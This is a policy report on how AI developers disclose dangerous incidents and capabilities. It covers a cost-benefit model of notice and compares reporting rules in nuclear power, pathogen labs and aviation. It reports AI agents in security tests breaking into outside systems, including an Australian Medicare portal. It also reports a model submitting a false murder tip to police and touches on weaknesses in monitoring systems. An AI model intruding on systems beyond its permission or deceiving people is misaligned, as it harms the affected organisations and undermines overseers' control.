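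*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the law. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

### Anthropic's intrusions at three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The earliest incidents dated from April.

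Anthropic began the review on Thursday, July 23, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and had identified the three incidents by Friday. It contacted the organisations on Monday, July 27, and published its account on July 30. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions, so they might never have learned of them without Anthropic's notice. It was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts, and four cases are now known. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic says it has notified all affected parties.

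The same Commission official said that Anthropic had also given notice before publication. If the Code applied and the five-day period began when the incidents were confirmed on July 24, the deadline was July 29, and Anthropic was either on time or about a day late. If the period began with the first suspicious transcripts on July 23, Anthropic could have been two days late.

Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the partner that ran the tests. Claude had internet access, contrary to its prompt. Anthropic later called the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, and wrote that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of them. If so, the incidents fall outside California's deception category, and without an injury the other categories don't apply either.

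### The Medicare portal in Australia

Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into the Medicare statistics portal after failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It retrieved public and non-public data from the portal, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. OpenAI's models reached four Australian government systems in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

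In November, the Australian government released emails and text messages that show what happened next. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), except where noted.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
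| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, read the email | 84 |
| September 15 | Staff confirm the flaw; the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency (Bot Mutiny) | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have been told by about this date | 92 |
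| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public at the United Nations, on September 23 in New York | 97 |

The prime minister's office learned of the breach after 92 days. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI noticed the breach, at least 29 while it investigated, and nine while the warning moved through the Australian government. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government's nine days also matter, because notice of a continuing attack would have needed to reach national cyber officials within hours.

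OpenAI said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. But it eventually sent a five-paragraph email that offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and it could have sent much the same message in August. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Altman met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, earlier in September, and that Marles said Altman did not mention the matter.

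Australia had no AI safety law that set a reporting deadline. For comparison, the EU Code's five-day deadline would have fallen on August 17, 24 days before the email, and California's 15-day deadline on August 27, 14 days before it. New York's 72-hour deadline, which does not apply until 2027, would have fallen on August 15. Even if one of these rules had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to report to its regulator, not to Services Australia. A developer could therefore meet all three deadlines without telling the organisation whose computers its agent had entered.

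On September 28, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported that Albanese then described the company as having been constructive and open since the breach became public. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee and outlined new internal safeguards, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The government has set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach has strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

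### US government websites and the Philadelphia police

Two days after Albanese's speech, OpenAI disclosed that its models might also have targeted government websites in the United States. Former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents could accidentally intrude on government systems (DiMolfetta 2026, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*).

On October 9, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

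No AI law clearly required a notice about the tip. SB 53 covers deception aimed at the developer, but the tip was aimed at the police. It also fell well short of the EU's definition of a serious incident. Police have an obvious interest in knowing that a lead in a murder case came from a machine, and a more plausible tip could have wasted detectives' time. A duty to tell the affected organisation would cover such cases better than a lower threshold for reports to regulators, under which a state emergency office would receive notices about spam.

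### Delays compared with the deadlines

| Incident | Company found it | Affected body told | Made public | From finding to notice | Legal deadline for telling a government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 11–13 (OpenAI) | July 20 | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI | Same day | EU: July 25, if the rules applied; apparently met |
| Three organisations, from April (Anthropic) | July 24 | July 27, two of the three | July 30 | 3 days | EU: July 29, if the rules applied; met or narrowly missed |
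| Medicare portal, June 19 (OpenAI) | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 | At least 29 days | None known |
| False police tip, July (Anthropic) | Within about two months | Within about two months | October 9 | Unclear | None clear |

In the Medicare case and Anthropic's earliest incident, the company took longer to notice the intrusion than to tell anyone about it afterward. Anthropic took at least 85 days to find that incident and three more to contact the victims. A deadline that runs from discovery does not shorten the time before discovery. A rule that did would have to require developers to check their agents' activity regularly, for example by reviewing test logs within a week.

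Public disclosures helped developers investigate incidents in 2026. Hugging Face's post helped OpenAI recognise its own agents, OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach during the wider review that followed. A confidential notice to one agency would not have prompted the same searches unless the agency had warned the other developers.

### Investigations

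Several governments began demanding records that companies had not volunteered. The AI Office made formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. In August, members of Congress asked OpenAI for key documents, with little success.

California has gone furthest. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 and blamed the Hugging Face intrusion on a lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The complaint cites 80 incidents, which OpenAI has acknowledged, involving lost control of models and access to outside networks, according to Talk Fuse's *California sues OpenAI over alleged safety failures and seeks reforms* (2026). If that figure is right, only a small fraction of the incidents have a publicly known government notice. The lawsuit could establish when OpenAI learned of each incident, since the company's own accounts have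 done so for only a few.

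## Why a developer would give notice or withhold it

When a developer finds a dangerous capability, few rules force it to tell a government, so its executives can weigh the choice as a sum. Notice pays when

B + p × D > C

A company weighing only its own interests would give notice when the benefit of doing so, plus the expected loss from staying silent, exceeds what it would lose by giving notice. The expected loss from silence is the chance that somebody discovers it multiplied by what the discovery would lose the company. Executives are unlikely to write this calculation down, and some would tell officials because they thought it right. The calculation is still useful for working out which laws or promises would change a reluctant company's mind.

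A government agency that receives notice may be able to help the developer. It may have classified knowledge that the company lacks, or it may find holes in the safeguards, as British testers did for OpenAI in 2025. Officials who have received candid notices may also be more patient when something goes wrong. After an accident, a dated notice could help the company show a court that it had taken care.

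A developer may withhold notice because officials could ask for a delay, which might let a rival release its own model first. Details may leak. Victims of a later attack could use the notice to prove that the company knew of the danger, although a court could usually order the company to hand over its test results anyway. The government might also respond with controls that the company didn't expect. The Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic in early 2026 and the Commerce Department's order that June, which led Anthropic to switch off its two best models, give other developers a reason to limit their contact with the government.

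### A worked example

Suppose a company's safety framework promises that it "will notify" CAISI when a model reaches the framework's biological threshold, so staying silent would violate SB 53. The company expects a new model to add $50 million in revenue a week. Its executives think there is a one in five chance that giving notice will delay the release by a week, an expected cost of $10 million, and they allow another $2 million for legal work and possible leaks. They value the agency's help and goodwill at $3 million. If they say nothing, they think there is a 10 per cent chance that California's attorney general will find out and win the maximum penalty of $1 million.

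Apart from the penalty, these figures are invented. The table changes them a little at a time, in millions of dollars.

| Case | B + p × D | C | Advantage of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3.1 | 12 | −8.9 |
| Discovery becomes certain | 4.0 | 12 | −8.0 |
| The penalty rises to $10 million | 4.0 | 12 | −8.0 |
| The chance of a delay falls to 2 per cent | 3.1 | 3 | +0.1 |
| Discovery also costs $100 million in lawsuits and lost customers | 13.1 | 12 | +1.1 |
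| The same, and the chance of discovery rises to 50 per cent | 53.5 | 12 | +41.5 |

The last case changes the result most, because the expected cost of silence is the chance of discovery multiplied by the cost of discovery. If the fine is the only consequence, silence is cheaper even when the company is certain to be caught. If discovery would cost a total of $101 million, giving notice is cheaper once the chance of discovery exceeds about 9 per cent.

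The example probably overstates how much a delay costs some companies, since customers who wait a week may still buy. But the penalty is small under any reasonable assumptions. The smallest company that California counts as large takes in about $9.6 million a week, nearly ten times the maximum fine for one violation.

### How likely discovery is

A capability finding, unlike an incident, has no victim who could reveal it. Even when there is an incident, AI companies alone decide what the public learns, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). Outsiders also can't easily infer a finding from what rivals have published because, as Pistillo notes, the companies' frameworks differ too much to check against one another. The chance of discovery therefore depends mostly on employees, outside testers and lawsuits.

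Companies that did disclose incidents in 2026 drew criticism from members of Congress. After OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had entered other organisations' systems, Representative Greg Casar and 18 other House Democrats asked for hearings with sworn testimony from the companies' chief executives, Common Dreams reported. Both companies sent Congress some information, but Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) announced in September that neither had been as transparent as he had asked. Anthropic's case is more discouraging for other developers, because two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

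Withholding information also drew criticism. That month Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited researchers who believed OpenAI had known by June about the hijacking of a German website. It asked when the company had learned that its agents might have used other sites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this. Lawmakers in all these cases were mainly angry about the incidents themselves, so the cases are only a rough guide to how Congress would treat a company that reported a capability before anyone was hurt.

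### Competitive pressure

Anthropic has given the fullest public account of why a developer might retreat from its promises. When it explained its rewritten policy in February 2026, it wrote that it had hoped to use evidence from its capability thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models came close to thresholds without clearly passing them, and this uncertainty left Anthropic with a "weak external case". It had supported a laboratory trial on biological risk, but such studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.

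Anthropic also cited Washington's turn towards competitiveness and growth. It said the strongest safeguards in its old policy might be impossible for one company to build, and pointed to a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Researchers at GovAI describe the main justification for changing Anthropic's policy as a collective action problem. A developer that slows down to add safeguards while others carry on would fall behind, and less careful companies could take the lead. The second justification they describe bears directly on notice. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The notification clause depended on the same decision, so Anthropic had the same incentive not to notify the government.

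The GovAI researchers accept that the problem is real but criticize Anthropic's response. They argue that if only regulation can solve it, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In their view, a real pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have moved governments to act, but a report admitting unacceptable risk will not if the company releases the model anyway. They say Anthropic could also have kept less demanding promises, such as requiring board approval before deploying models above a set capability level. They add that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

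Anthropic's argument explains why it dropped the pause much better than why it dropped the notification clause, which its announcement didn't mention. A company loses little ground by sending a letter to CAISI unless officials respond by delaying the model. Anthropic also wrote that the ASL-3 safeguards, which would have triggered a notice, had come at a reasonable cost.

A conditional promise could reduce the pressure further. Anthropic's new policy commits it to try to match a rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is similar. A developer could similarly promise to inform CAISI of threshold findings once two of its main rivals make the same promise.

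### Agreements between competitors

Developers could also agree that they will all give notice, but antitrust law makes company lawyers wary of agreements between rivals. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company that commits a criminal violation can be fined up to $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum.

This risk depends on what the companies agree to do. An agreement to hold back every model above a threshold would limit what customers can buy, so a court would examine it closely. An agreement that each company will send its own findings to CAISI would not affect prices or release dates. A company that gives notice without any agreement with other companies faces no risk under section 1.

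Antitrust problems are more likely if rivals share unpublished scores and release plans with each other, because they could use the information to time their own launches. Sending those details only to the government avoids most of the problem. Congress addressed a similar worry in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 by exempting exchanges of cyber threat information from antitrust law, but that exemption wouldn't obviously cover a finding about biological weapons.

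### Protection for employees who report

Employees can raise the chance of discovery more than anyone else, because they see the test results. Their legal position was weak in 2024, when staff from several AI companies published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", reproduced in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about involved no illegal act.

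In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's severance and nondisclosure terms illegally restricted staff, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

SB 53 has since given some safety staff a right to report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. That burden matters because companies rarely cite safety complaints when they fire someone.

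An earlier case at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to establish the real reason. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who left in 2024, sent the board a memo about security he considered terrible. By his account, summarised in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, the company then looked for a reason to fire him, chose a leak that contained nothing secret, and told him he would have kept his job without the memo. OpenAI has said his concerns did not lead to his departure.

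### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

The most recent dispute concerns three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI announced on October 9 that it had parted ways with them the previous week, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said it did so because a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't say publicly what information was involved.

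The researchers had published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups the day before. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

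On October 22, the Wall Street Journal reported that security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the firings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected a leak of model designs and that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

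The published facts fit either account. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people who work on security use them routinely. A company that had just had an alleged spy in its offices had good reason to be strict, but it could still have been stricter with staff whose work embarrassed it. Either way, a researcher considering telling an outside evaluator such as METR about a worrying result now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after similar contacts. SB 53 would probably not protect such a conversation, since METR is neither a government authority nor a manager inside the company.

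Twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on October 29, asking him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information and to say whether OpenAI had dismissed others for raising concerns. Their letter, described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), also cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face intrusion, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the report is right, executives put the release schedule ahead of a safety warning even when it came from inside the company, where raising it carried no risk of leaks or government control.

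### Reasons to overstate a danger

A developer may also gain from making a model sound more dangerous than it is. A frightening notice can attract press coverage, lead investors to think the product is powerful, and support calls for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. OpenAI faced such suspicions in 2019, when it held back its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse. It released the full model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

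Anthropic originally planned to use threshold findings as evidence when urging governments to act. It was open about this purpose, but the plan gave it some reason to interpret doubtful results as signs of danger. Its admission that the results were ambiguous counts against the suspicion that it did so. Officials can guard against such bias by asking for the test data and checking whether the company has acted on its own warning. A warning is more believable from a developer that postpones a profitable release than from one that launches the model the same day.

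### Four remedies

Each remedy below changes a different part of the calculation. The table applies them one at a time to the starting case, in which withholding notice was better for the developer by $8.9 million. The assumed effects are again only illustrative.

| Remedy | Assumed effect | Advantage of notice ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Legal and leak costs fall from $2 million to $0.5 million | −7.4 |
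| Required notice for all | A week's delay costs half as much, because rivals face the same risk | −3.9 |
| Outside testers who report directly | A 90 per cent chance that officials learn of the finding anyway, which brings the fine and all the costs of notice | +2.7 |
| Reward for early notice | Benefits rise by $10 million | +1.1 |

A safe harbour is a promise that officials won't use a notice against the company that sends it, much like the immunity US aviation regulators offer pilots who report their own mistakes. It would ease the company's legal worries but wouldn't address delay, the largest cost in the example. It should protect only the notice, since a company could otherwise escape liability for a danger by reporting it and then doing nothing.

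Requiring every frontier developer to give notice would address the collective action problem most directly. It would also end the legal disadvantage that SB 53 creates for companies that promise notice. But in the example, a developer facing a $1 million penalty would still do better to stay silent, so the requirement would need larger fines or a better chance that violations are discovered.

If outside testers could report directly to officials, a company would have less reason to withhold a finding. Officials would probably hear of it anyway, so silence would no longer save the company from a delay, and it might as well get the credit for speaking first. Testers don't have that freedom now. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks in the summer testing OpenAI's monitoring system, and METR published weaknesses in the version it examined. OpenAI told METR that it had patched those affecting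 production, but METR had not checked. In October OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Whether those contracts let assessors report to CAISI without the company's permission will matter more than how many assessors it hires.

Rewards could include a guaranteed quick answer from the agency, which would require little from the government and reduce the expected delay. Rewards could also encourage developers to exaggerate, so an agency should grant them only after its own tests support the finding. The Justice Department's leniency programme for cartels, which spares the first member to confess, works because every member fears that another will confess first. A developer with a dangerous model has no co-conspirators, but it would have a similar fear if its testers and employees were free to report.

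Governments could also reward those employees. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases. The same share of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $300,000 at most, which is poor compensation for a researcher who may lose a well-paid job.

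## Hazard reporting in nuclear power, pathogen laboratories and aviation

In the United States, reactor operators, laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and aircraft makers must report some hazards before anyone is hurt. California and New York mostly require AI developers to report incidents only after an injury. The older rules have been in force for decades, long enough to see what works. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that a company can leave a regulator uninformed even when it must report hazards within 24 hours.

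### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor in the country. An operator that declares an emergency must call the NRC right after telling state or local authorities, and within an hour of the declaration. The federal regulation *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (eCFR) sets three deadlines for reporting lesser events.

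| Deadline | Events |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The operator departs from the plant's operating limits in an emergency to protect the public |
| 4 hours | The operating limits force a shutdown; a safety system unexpectedly stops a running reactor; the company plans a news release about a safety matter or tells another agency about it |
| 8 hours | Safety barriers seriously degrade; the plant is in a condition that nobody has analysed and that significantly weakens safety; a fault could have stopped a vital safety system from working |

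The eight-hour group covers hazards as well as harm. If technicians find that a cooling system would have failed if needed, the operator must report it even though no harm has occurred. The operator need not report a single broken pump if a spare in the same system was working. While an event continues, the operator must also report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood", without waiting for an explanation.

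The calls go to a duty officer at NRC headquarters. In 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC issued a notice describing the post as staffed 24 hours a day and reachable on a dedicated telephone line.

The operator must also send a written report within 60 days of discovering the event. eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires the report to be clear to a reader who knows reactors but not that particular plant. The report gives the cause of each failure (if known), the model number of each failed part, any similar events at the plant, the planned repairs and a person to contact with questions. California's form for AI incidents has no question about the cause.

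Operators file these written reports in the low hundreds each year. NRC staff screen them for near-accidents and estimate how likely each event was to lead to core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million.

A chain of reports probably prevented a serious accident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. The NRC told similar plants to inspect their tubes. In March 2002, workers repairing similar cracks at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had let the plant postpone its inspection by several weeks, partly because the company had given it false information.

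Too many reports can also be a problem. In 2000 the NRC stopped requiring reports on some events "of little or no safety significance" (NRC, *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations*, 2000). It is now rewriting many of its rules under a presidential order to speed up licensing. The first major change to reactor rules under that order concerned test data for new designs (gHale, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, 2026), but the agency has also proposed changing how plants report security events (American Nuclear Society, *NRC proposes security regulation changes*).

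### Suppliers of reactor parts

Companies that make safety parts for reactors have a reporting duty of their own, although most have no reactor licence. Suppose an engineer at a valve maker finishes documenting a flaw on Monday, March 1, 2027, in a valve that the company has already delivered. The deadlines in eCFR's *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect* would run as follows:

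1. By April 30, the company must decide whether the flaw could create a substantial safety hazard, or send the NRC an interim report saying when it will know.
2. If it finished its evaluation on April 30 and found a hazard, it must tell a director or senior officer by May 7, five working days later.
3. That officer must notify the NRC within two days, by May 9.
4. A written report is due within 30 days of the officer learning of the defect, by June 6.

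The NRC could therefore wait 69 days for the first notice. The company can't extend that time by continuing to study the flaw, because it must file an interim report by day 60 if its evaluation is unfinished.

eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* defines "discovery" as the completion of the document that first identifies the flaw. This gives inspectors a date to check, although a slow engineer can still postpone it. A director who "knowingly and consciously" fails to give notice faces a personal civil penalty, and a wilful violation can be a crime. SB 53's fines fall on the company.

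The rule has two gaps that would matter for AI. A supplier generally need not report a flaw in a part until it has delivered the part or offered it for acceptance. Suppliers of "commercial grade" items, which aren't made specially for nuclear safety, are exempt, though a buyer must arrange checks that such an item is good enough before using it in a safety system. A general-purpose AI model sold to millions of customers would be much more like a commercial grade item than like a reactor valve.

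### Pathogen laboratories

The federal government keeps a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents. A laboratory must register to hold one unless an exemption applies. Under eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments*, a registration covers one site and named agents and activities for at most three years, and the attorney general's staff check the people in charge. In 2023 the Federal Select Agent Program had 8,599 active security assessments of individuals and denied access to 17 people.

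Each laboratory must appoint a Responsible Official who is physically present at the site and can respond to incidents there. The laboratory must immediately report the theft or loss of an agent to the health or agriculture department's programme and to the police, even if it later recovers the material (eCFR). It must also immediately report any release that exposes a worker or escapes the main containment barriers. In both cases, a fuller form is due within seven calendar days of discovery, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*.

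Laboratories need the health secretary's approval before starting any of the three types of experiment listed in eCFR's *Restricted experiments*, including work that could make an agent resistant to drugs and so harder to control. They also need approval to keep the products of these experiments. This rule comes closest to advance notice of a dangerous AI capability, because the government learns of the danger before it exists and can refuse to allow the experiment.

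Laboratories filed 215 reports of releases in 2023. One worker fell ill, and nobody passed an infection to anyone else. Laboratories also reported eight losses, all of them record-keeping errors, and no thefts. USDA and HHS received 83 reports of all kinds between February 2003 and December 2006, according to their *Report to Congress on Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents* (2007). That is about 21 a year, roughly a tenth of the number of release reports in 2023. Laboratories probably became more willing to report small events, but the totals alone can't rule out that accidents became more common.

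Laboratories rarely cause outbreaks, so it is hard to show how many these reports have prevented. The best evidence of their value comes from May 2015, when a private laboratory in Maryland reported live anthrax in a sample that the army's Dugway Proving Ground had supposedly killed. Investigators then discovered that Dugway had sent live samples to nearly 200 laboratories over more than a decade. The rules now require a laboratory to report immediately if it can't explain why a procedure for killing a pathogen failed, or if it learns of the failure after moving the material elsewhere.

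### Aviation

An aircraft maker must tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about a defect that has caused, or could cause, any of thirteen listed problems, such as an engine failure, a fire or a fault that interferes with control of the aircraft. CustomsMobile's *Applicability and definitions* gives the deadline as 24 hours after the maker "has determined" that the failure or defect occurred. Reports due on a weekend can wait until Monday.

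Airlines and other operators report accidents to a different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates but doesn't regulate. eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* requires them to notify the Board immediately after an accident or a listed serious incident, such as a fire in flight or an airliner landing on the wrong runway. They must file a written report within 10 days of an accident, but for an incident only if the Board asks.

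Pilots can also report their own mistakes in confidence. The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA runs it, so the reports don't go to the agency that could punish the pilot. NASA removes names and returns the strip of the form that identifies the pilot, who can keep it as proof of the report.

A federal regulation bars the FAA from using safety reports submitted to NASA as evidence for penalties, except where they concern accidents or crimes. Under an FAA advisory circular, a pilot who unintentionally broke a rule also avoids a fine or suspension by reporting to NASA within 10 days, if the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

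The scheme grew out of a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew had not heard about it. NASA now typically receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and publishes many of them without names. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can reveal that a problem exists but not how common it is.

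### What Boeing told the regulator about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. On both fatal flights, a false sensor reading activated the software repeatedly. The aircraft also had an alert to tell the crew if its two sensors disagreed, which happens only when one malfunctions, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*.

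The dates below come from JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) and *DeFazio, Larsen, and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA*, a 2021 letter from the leaders of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee.

| Date | Event | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Boeing staff plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an older system | Separate FAA teams receive fragments about MCAS |
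| March 2017 | The FAA certifies the aircraft | It has still not recognised how MCAS could overpower the pilots |
| August 2017 | Boeing finds that the sensor alert doesn't work on more than 80 per cent of the aircraft, and plans a fix for 2020 | Nothing about the fault |
| October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes, killing 189 people | Boeing reports the faulty alert after the crash |
| March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes, killing 157 people | |

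Boeing knew about the broken alert for about 14 months before it told the FAA. The 24-hour rule probably never applied, because it depends on the maker's own determination and Boeing didn't consider the fault a safety issue. The committee's leaders agreed that it wasn't one. However, the FAA's acting head wrote in 2019 that the alert had to work on every aircraft once it was part of the approved design, so Boeing had apparently broken a different rule by building hundreds more aircraft without a working alert.

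Boeing also had more important evidence from a simulator, where one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to a mistaken MCAS activation. Federal guidelines assumed a response within four. Boeing didn't have to share that result with the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler, and the House investigators wrote that the case "argues strongly for a disclosure requirement". The simulator result resembles an AI developer's capability test, since it revealed a danger before anyone was hurt and no rule required the company to report it.

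Two parts of the system therefore failed. The duty to report depended on Boeing's judgement about its own product and didn't cover alarming test results. The FAA also lets some company employees act on its behalf, so the person who should have questioned that judgement worked for Boeing too. One of these employees agreed to delay the repair of the alert, and another signed off on the 2013 plan. According to the minutes, staff feared that presenting MCAS as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

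Earlier notice about the alert alone might not have saved the aircraft, and the FAA did too little after the first crash, which was a much stronger warning. After that crash, of a Lion Air flight, the agency estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It reminded pilots of an emergency procedure but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

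### Which features AI could adopt

| Feature | Closest equivalent for AI now | Does it need a licensing system? |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | New York's registration of large developers, which doesn't cover what their models can do | Yes |
| Resident inspectors | Outside testers working under contract | Yes, if the company is not to be able to end the arrangement |
| Agreed event categories | The October 2026 federal guidance on control incidents; the EU Code's list of harms | No |
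| A named duty officer | Federal reporting channels at several agencies | No |
| Immunity | None for a company's own notices | No, but there must be a penalty to waive |
| Published lessons | Companies' own accounts; annual state reports from 2027 | No |

A licence identifies who must report to the regulator and describes the safe condition against which faults are judged, and the regulator can revoke it. A reactor's licence sets its operating limits, so the operator usually knows when it has crossed one.

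The NRC also bases its own inspectors at every reactor site, where they can notice an event that the operator failed to report. An AI company could invite inspectors in, but it could limit what they saw or send them home. The evaluators that Amodei proposed in November would need a statute to have the same protection from this as the NRC's inspectors. Boeing's case shows the danger of relying on a company's own staff instead.

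Reporting duties can reach unlicensed companies, however. Buyers of reactor parts must state in their contracts when the defect-reporting rule applies, so the supplier knows of its duty when it takes the order. A federal agency that buys AI models could require the developer to report dangerous findings within a set number of days. The duty would cover only companies that sell to the government, and the main sanction would be loss of the contract.

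Developers and agencies could agree on event categories now, based on the nuclear rules. A category for faults that "could have prevented" a safeguard from working would cover a failed monitoring system even if no model had exploited the failure. For example, a developer might report whenever an agent with internet access had run unmonitored for more than an hour, or a filter for biological questions had missed more than a set share of test prompts. These thresholds would need testing, and the NRC's experience suggests removing categories that produce mostly trivial reports.

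A duty officer is probably the cheapest improvement. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach went to a general inbox in Australia, whereas a reactor operator has a dedicated line to a person on shift. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave. At $300,000 each, they would cost $1.5 million a year, at least a tenth of CAISI's budget. It would be cheaper to have CISA's existing 24-hour operations centre take AI reports too and give its staff a list of specialists to wake.

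The FAA's promise of immunity is valuable to pilots because the agency can suspend their licences. Federal officials have few penalties to waive for an AI developer, so a similar promise would have to come mainly from states, or from Congress if it passed a reporting law. CAISI has no enforcement powers, so it could receive candid reports much as NASA does. But NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among thousands, while reports from only a handful of frontier developers would be harder to anonymise. The pilots' scheme protects individuals who admit mistakes but gave Boeing no protection, and a scheme like it for AI engineers could leave their employers fully liable.

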